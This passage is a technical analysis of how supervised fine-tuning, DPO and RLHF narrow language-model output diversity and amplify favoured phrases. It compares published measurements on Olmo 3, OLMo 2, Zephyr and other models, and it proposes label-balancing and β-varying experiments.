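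Averaging the gaps across prompts can create a false remainder. The solution is to predict the rate for each prompt separately and then average the predictions. This requires a gap for each prompt, but many datasets have only one label per pair. A reward model can estimate the gap by scoring the same answer with and without the phrase, but its errors pass through the same exponential. If its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the predicted rate of a rare phrase at β = 0.1 will be about 65% too high on average, which can hide a real remainder.

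### Changing the optimiser or the labels

The 10% has three possible explanations. The table shows what each predicts if the developer retrains the model with a higher β, with every label reversed, or with labels that are neutral about the phrase on every kind of prompt. These predictions assume that any effect of the training process multiplies the odds by the same factor in each run.

| Explanation | β = 0.2 | Reversed labels | Neutral labels |
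|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.1, and the process multiplies the odds by four | 6.3% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Gap of 0.24 on every prompt | 3.2% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Gap of 1 on a tenth of prompts, 0 on the rest | 6.9% | 0.9% | 1% |

Doubling β while keeping the same labels halves the contribution of the preference. This would reveal a preference gap of 0.24 that is the same for every prompt, but it would hardly distinguish an effect of the optimisation process from a gap that varies between prompts. Breaking the results down by prompt would separate the two, because the process in this example makes the phrase more common everywhere, while a varying gap makes it common only in eulogies and toasts.

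The assumption of a constant factor may fail. With one label per pair, for instance, DPO can keep widening the gap between two responses for as long as it runs, whatever the value of β. Counting the phrase at several points during a run helps to detect this. If its rate levels off near the predicted 2.7%, training is approaching the target. If the rate passes 2.7% and keeps rising, either the prediction is wrong or training is not approaching the target.

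A developer can also keep the labels and change the algorithm. DPO and RLHF have the same target, so if the phrase appears at different rates, the difference must come from something the target formula leaves out. That could be the reward model, which only RLHF uses and which may misjudge the phrase. Labelling DPO's pairs with the same reward model would make the comparison fairer. The experiments that changed the direction of the KL penalty were less informative here, because they changed the target too.

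Reversing the labels changes the sign of g. In the example, the log odds rise by 2.4 with the original labels and by 0.4 with the reversed ones. The preference contributes half the difference, 1.0, and the process contributes half the sum, 1.4. But a model trained on reversed labels learns to write worse answers in every respect. DPO would also push down the responses that raters liked, and because the squeezing effect depends on how improbable the rejected response is, it would probably differ between the two runs.

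Random labels don't systematically reward bad writing, and the random-reward experiments in mathematics used the same idea. But random labels can still favour the phrase by chance. If 400 pairs have the phrase in exactly one response, the share in which that response is preferred has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a single labelling can easily favour the phrase as much as the raters did. Researchers would have to average over several labellings or force an even split.

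The labels can be balanced for the phrase alone, which leaves the other preferences intact. Suppose that in 600 pairs where only one response contains the phrase, raters chose that response 315 times. Removing 30 of those 315 pairs leaves 285 on each side. In the example, the gap varies between eulogies and other prompts, so each group has to be balanced separately. If the phrase still becomes common after training on the balanced data, a preference for the phrase itself is probably not the reason. Raters may still be rewarding something that tends to accompany it, such as a solemn tone, so this result alone would not prove that the optimiser was responsible.

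### Tests that need no retraining

People or a reward model can measure g directly by judging matched pairs of responses that differ only in the phrase. The counterfactual pairs for jargon and lists are close to this design, but OpenAI's comparison of responses with and without creature words let the rest of the response vary. Matched pairs provide no information about the training process, but g is needed to calculate the remainder.

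Sampling the SFT reference model at a lower temperature shows how much sharpening alone could increase the phrase's frequency. If the model uses the phrase in 10% of its answers at a temperature of 0.7, matching the preference-tuned model's rate, sharpening could explain the whole increase without any preference for the phrase, though the match wouldn't prove that it did. If the phrase becomes rarer at lower temperatures, simple sharpening is an unlikely explanation. It remains possible because the software applies temperature to each token, while the target formula applies to whole responses.

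Finally, one can count how often the phrase appears in outputs from checkpoints saved after each training stage. This shows when the phrase became common, but each stage usually introduces new data along with a new method, so the timing alone doesn't show which of them was the cause. This test is the easiest to run on open models, and much of the evidence on which stages reduce variety comes from such comparisons.

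### Three lines of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They belong to three lines of training that start from the same base model:

- Think, the reasoning branch, goes through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct goes through the same kinds of stage with different data, and answers without writing out its reasoning first.
- RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

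The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics. They removed the written-out reasoning and measured the average embedding distance between the final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's score:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
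|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

In both of the lines that used SFT, SFT accounts for more of the lost diversity than DPO does. But Instruct's 38-point loss is measured from the base model, and its SFT started from the Think model after SFT. That model had 38% of the original diversity left, and Instruct's SFT raised this by 24 points, to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because Think learned from the answers of two models, whereas Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test the number of sources separately from the other things that changed.

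DPO's effect differed just as much, removing about a tenth of the remaining diversity in Think and more than a third in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little diversity left to lose. Both answers in a pair would be close to the model's usual answer, so training on them would change little. But the preference data also differed. The two DPO stages drew on the same pool of prompts, and Instruct's added longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Training each SFT model on the other's preference pairs would show whether the starting point or the preference content mattered more.

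RL-Zero kept nearly all of its diversity but gained much less in quality than Think and Instruct. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems in one test set, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Another language model judged RL-Zero's stories about as good as the base model's, but preferred those of Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A model can keep its diversity because training has changed its stories very little.

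Some of the lost variety was also mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity remained, but on one set of programming problems less than 10% did. Nearly all of the fall on those problems therefore came from removing wrong answers. A preference for correct answers would cause this loss even with a perfect optimiser.

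They also tested whether writing out the reasoning caused the narrowing, by making the Think models answer directly. Diversity did not recover, apart from small increases on stories and on the instruction-following test. The narrowing therefore came mostly from the trained weights, not the response format.

### Why this does not settle repetition across prompts

The average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. Among 16 answers to one prompt, the effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. But the length-corrected distinct n-gram score stayed stable or rose.

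The measurements can't show whether the models had started to overuse particular phrases, because Karouzos and colleagues calculated every score within the answers to a single prompt and then averaged over prompts. Such scores can miss a phrase that appears once in the answers to each prompt, as in the nine invented outputs, and can fall without any phrase recurring across prompts.

The same design could provide the missing measurement. Sampling 16 answers to each of 500 story prompts gives 8,000 stories per checkpoint. Counting phrases across each checkpoint's stories would show whether a favourite expression spread during SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning.

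### Which stage gets the blame

In the 2022 essay *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the pseudonymous writer janus initially attributed the narrow answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to RLHF. Janus later added a correction saying that OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF. OpenAI had used SFT on examples that included model outputs people had rated highly. Preferences can therefore shape a model through the choice of SFT examples, without preference optimisation.

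A year later, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries less diverse, both for the same prompt and across prompts. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following, so even the early evidence against RLHF depended on the task.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes the narrowing to DPO rather than SFT. The main evidence comes from Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B. At each training stage, Liu drew ten answers to each of 200 factual questions and grouped answers whose letter pairs overlapped enough. A question counted as collapsed if all ten answers fell into one group.

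| Model and stage | Collapsed questions | Average groups per question |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr: base | 0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr: after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr: after DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3: base | 0% | 9.46 |
| Tülu 3: after SFT | 0% | 9.02 |
| Tülu 3: after DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The percentages for Zephyr correspond to three collapsed questions after SFT and eight after DPO, so the evidence against DPO is five extra questions. The average number of groups fell by about the same amount at both stages. In Tülu 3, SFT lowered the number of groups and the later stages raised it. Both recipes used β = 0.1 for DPO, so the nominal penalty strength does not explain the different results.

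Liu has stronger evidence that DPO sharpens the probabilities of individual tokens. The average entropy per token fell from 1.175 nats (units based on natural logarithms) in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so DPO reduced it more than twice as much as SFT did. This agrees with Ren and Sutherland's finding that top-ranked tokens gained probability during DPO.

The share of collapsed questions depends heavily on answer length. For the finished Qwen3-14B, it fell from 32% when answers were capped at 40 tokens to 8% when the cap was 200. Liu also raised that model's sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.5, which cut the share from 62% to 38% on 50 questions. If training had only sharpened the distribution, a high enough temperature should restore most of the variety, but a token-level temperature of 1.5 is only a rough test of this.

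### Two measurements of OLMo 2

The choice of measure can change which stage looks worst, even within one family of models. Khoriaty and colleagues applied their diversity score, which is based on how unlikely each new response is under a base model, to the four stages of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested the same family by giving a model the probabilities of a few options, asking it to pick one at random, and repeating the request 200 times. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested probabilities and the observed frequencies, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

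| Stage | Diversity score | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.236 |
| SFT | 0.329 | 0.321 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.281 | 0.442 |

SFT caused about three quarters of the total loss in the diversity score. SFT and DPO each caused a little over two fifths of the increase in sampling error.

Part of the drop in the diversity score at SFT may come from the prompt format. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model each prompt as plain text and gave the later models the same prompt inside a chat template, the fixed markup that separates a user's turn from the model's. They also scored only the opening of each response, to equalise lengths. On a smaller set of 39 prompts chosen to allow varied answers, SFT still accounted for the largest share of the loss of diversity, just over three fifths.

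Jang and colleagues found that the failure can occur without preference training. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter instruction model, which its makers say had SFT but no RLHF, had an average error of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model. The amount of training alone doesn't explain the failure either. Qwen2.5's base model had an error of 0.20, and a version with trillions more tokens of ordinary pretraining, mostly for coding, had 0.17, while the instruction-tuned version had 0.54.

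They also varied the size of the weight change from training by multiplying the difference between the base and SFT weights by a number α and adding the result to the base weights. For OLMo 2, the error rose from 0.236 at α = 0 to 0.317 at α = 1 and 0.410 at α = 1.25. This is good evidence that the weight change causes the failure, but it doesn't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the training data, because both produced the weight change.

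In the same experiments, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of its answers when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When told not to choose 42, it chose 37 52% of the time. Raters would have little reason to prefer one number to another, so a strong preference for 42 among them seems an unlikely cause. The SFT examples, or habits learned from human text, could still make 42 more likely.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, kept the optimiser and changed the reward. Before training, a small Qwen2.5 model gave heads a probability of 67.8% when the prompt described a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. They then trained it using GRPO with a reward that is positive when an outcome is rarer in the sampled group than it should be and negative when it is too common. The probability of heads fell to 4.1%. GRPO can therefore move a model towards a requested distribution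 when the reward measures how closely the sampled frequencies match that distribution.

Their analysis also isolates a small effect of the optimiser. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. With this reward, the subtraction adds a slight push towards fewer outcomes, with a weight of 1 divided by the group size. For groups of 64, the push shifts the optimum by at most 0.016 on the same error scale. With an ordinary reward that depends only on the response itself, subtracting the average shrinks the expected update by a constant factor and adds no such push, so this effect can't explain narrowing in standard preference training.

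### What supervised fine-tuning does on its own

Skobelev and colleagues show that imitation does not always make a model less varied than its examples, even if SFT causes much of the narrowing. They measure the probability that two independent draws from the model match, and divide it by the same probability for the data the model should imitate. The model is too repetitive if this ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

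Let p be the distribution of next tokens in the data and b the average error of models fitted to separate samples of that data. The expected ratio is then

1 + (variance between fits + |b|² + 2 p·b) / (match probability of p)

The first two terms in the brackets can only add repetition. For example, suppose two names are equally common in the data, and models fitted to different samples learn splits of 60–40 or 40–60. The errors average out to zero across models, but each model has a match probability of 52% instead of 50%. The last term, which multiplies each token's true probability by its average error and sums the products, can be negative. If the model tends to underestimate common tokens, this term can outweigh the others and leave the model too varied.

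In their experiments on survey answers, three of the four starting models were too repetitive, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After SFT on enough human answers, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and SFT moved them towards 1 whether they began above or below it. They also prove that the gap between the two match probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the data to the model, so a model that fits its data closely can't be much more repetitive than the data.

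This supports Karouzos and colleagues' emphasis on data. A model that perfectly imitates two other models' answers will be as narrow as those answers. In the three-part split, that narrowness counts toward the reference model's share, and changing β in the next stage won't show where it came from.

### Separating entropy from closeness to the reference

Two published methods each change one part of preference training, which makes them useful as experiments as well as remedies. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, start from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It equals the cross-entropy (the average of −log p_ref over the model's own responses) minus the model's entropy. Minimising it therefore favours responses that the reference model finds probable, and also favours variety. Their objective gives the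 two jobs separate weights:

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

Solving for the optimum as before gives

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

When α equals β, this is the ordinary target. When α is larger, the optimum is the ordinary target raised to the power β/α, which is equivalent to sampling whole responses at a temperature of α/β. In the coffee example with β = 0.1 and an indifferent reference model, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the share of coffee from 98.3% to 88%, and α = 1 restores the raters' 60–40 split. If the reference model had favoured coffee by 9 to 1, α = 1 would give coffee a 65% share. The method therefore weakens the reference model's imbalance as well as the amplification of the raters' preference.

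Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public preference dataset and then asked for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The DPO model kept using the same name for the doctor, and both of its stories printed in the paper are about a Dr. Amelia. Sampling it at a token-level temperature of 1.4 gave more varied stories but also strings of non-words. Their method, with α twice as large as β, increased variety while degrading the text much less. They found that quality declined when α was too high and that values between β and 1 gave the best results.

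The model and the labels stayed the same, so the result shows that the objective contributes to repeated names. It doesn't show which part of the objective is responsible, because a larger α also reduces the influence of the rewards. Ordinary DPO with β = 0.2 reduces that influence by the same amount as α = 0.2 but leaves the reference model's odds intact, so comparing it with α = 0.2 would separate the effects.

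More entropy can make a rare phrase more common. If there were only two possible texts and the target gave the one with the phrase a probability of 2.7%, doubling α would raise that to 14%, because a higher temperature brings the odds closer to even. With many possible texts, the result depends on how the probability is spread among those that contain the phrase and those that don't.

Slocum and colleagues also argue that ordinary training removes harmless variation between synonyms, because the optimum will choose one word nearly all the time even when raters are split almost evenly. Their argument is convincing for splits of 60–40 or for much smaller values of β. But an exactly even split changes nothing, and at β = 0.1 a 51–49 split multiplies the odds of the preferred word by only 1.5.

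### Choosing rare responses as the preferred ones

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, leave the DPO loss unchanged, with β = 0.1, and change which responses go into the pairs. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. Sample a pool of responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put the high-scoring responses in one set and the low-scoring ones in another.
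3. Choose the rarest response in the high-scoring set as the preferred one.
4. Choose the most common response in the low-scoring set as the rejected one.

Rarity can mean a low probability under the model, an uncommon word, or the verdict of another language model that compares the responses.

In one DivPO experiment, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, birthplace and job in a fixed format. The model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Every correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 1, so DivPO paired valid answers with each other and preferred those with rare details over those with common ones. Some additional pairs contrasted valid with invalid answers. The researchers measured diversity as the number of different names, birthplaces or jobs divided by the number of valid answers. When the model generated new responses throughout training,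 DivPO raised average diversity by up to 30% compared with the original model and by up to 46% compared with DPO.

DPO can therefore make outputs more varied if the labels favour variety. The loss and β were ordinary, so the content of the preferences determined the direction of the change.

In this experiment, the labels for the DPO baseline preferred valid answers to invalid ones and were meant to be neutral about names. According to the target formula, training should have removed the invalid answers and left the names in their original proportions. But Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO reduced diversity, especially when it trained on newly generated responses. This loss seems to come from the training process rather than from the preferences in the labels.

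Two other explanations need checking first. Some names may have appeared more often in valid answers by chance, which would have given them an advantage. Balancing the names across preferred and rejected responses would remove that advantage. The diversity ratio also tends to fall as the number of valid answers grows, because a larger sample contains more repeats. If DPO increased the number of valid answers from 5,000 to 10,000, the ratio would fall even if every name kept the same probability. Comparing equal numbers of valid answers would remove this effect.

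### The tests that phrases still need

None of these experiments reverses, randomises or balances ordinary preference labels and then counts how often a phrase appears in responses to unrelated prompts. *Antislop* varied both the algorithm and β, but its labels deliberately penalised the phrases, so it can't show how a slight, unintended preference grows. The random-reward experiments used no preference labels. Juzek and Ward had no checkpoint between the base model and the finished one, and Hamilton and Mimno counted names only in the output of finished models.

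The open Olmo 3 models would allow a direct test. Researchers could pick a phrase and use matched pairs to estimate its reward gap on different kinds of prompt. They could then run DPO four times from an SFT checkpoint, using the original labels and phrase-balanced labels, each at two values of β. Sampling from the SFT checkpoint, which is the reference model, would give the phrase's baseline frequency. The difference between the original and balanced runs would estimate how much the preference for the phrase contributes, and any rise above the baseline in the balanced runs would point to the training process or to features that accompany the phrase.
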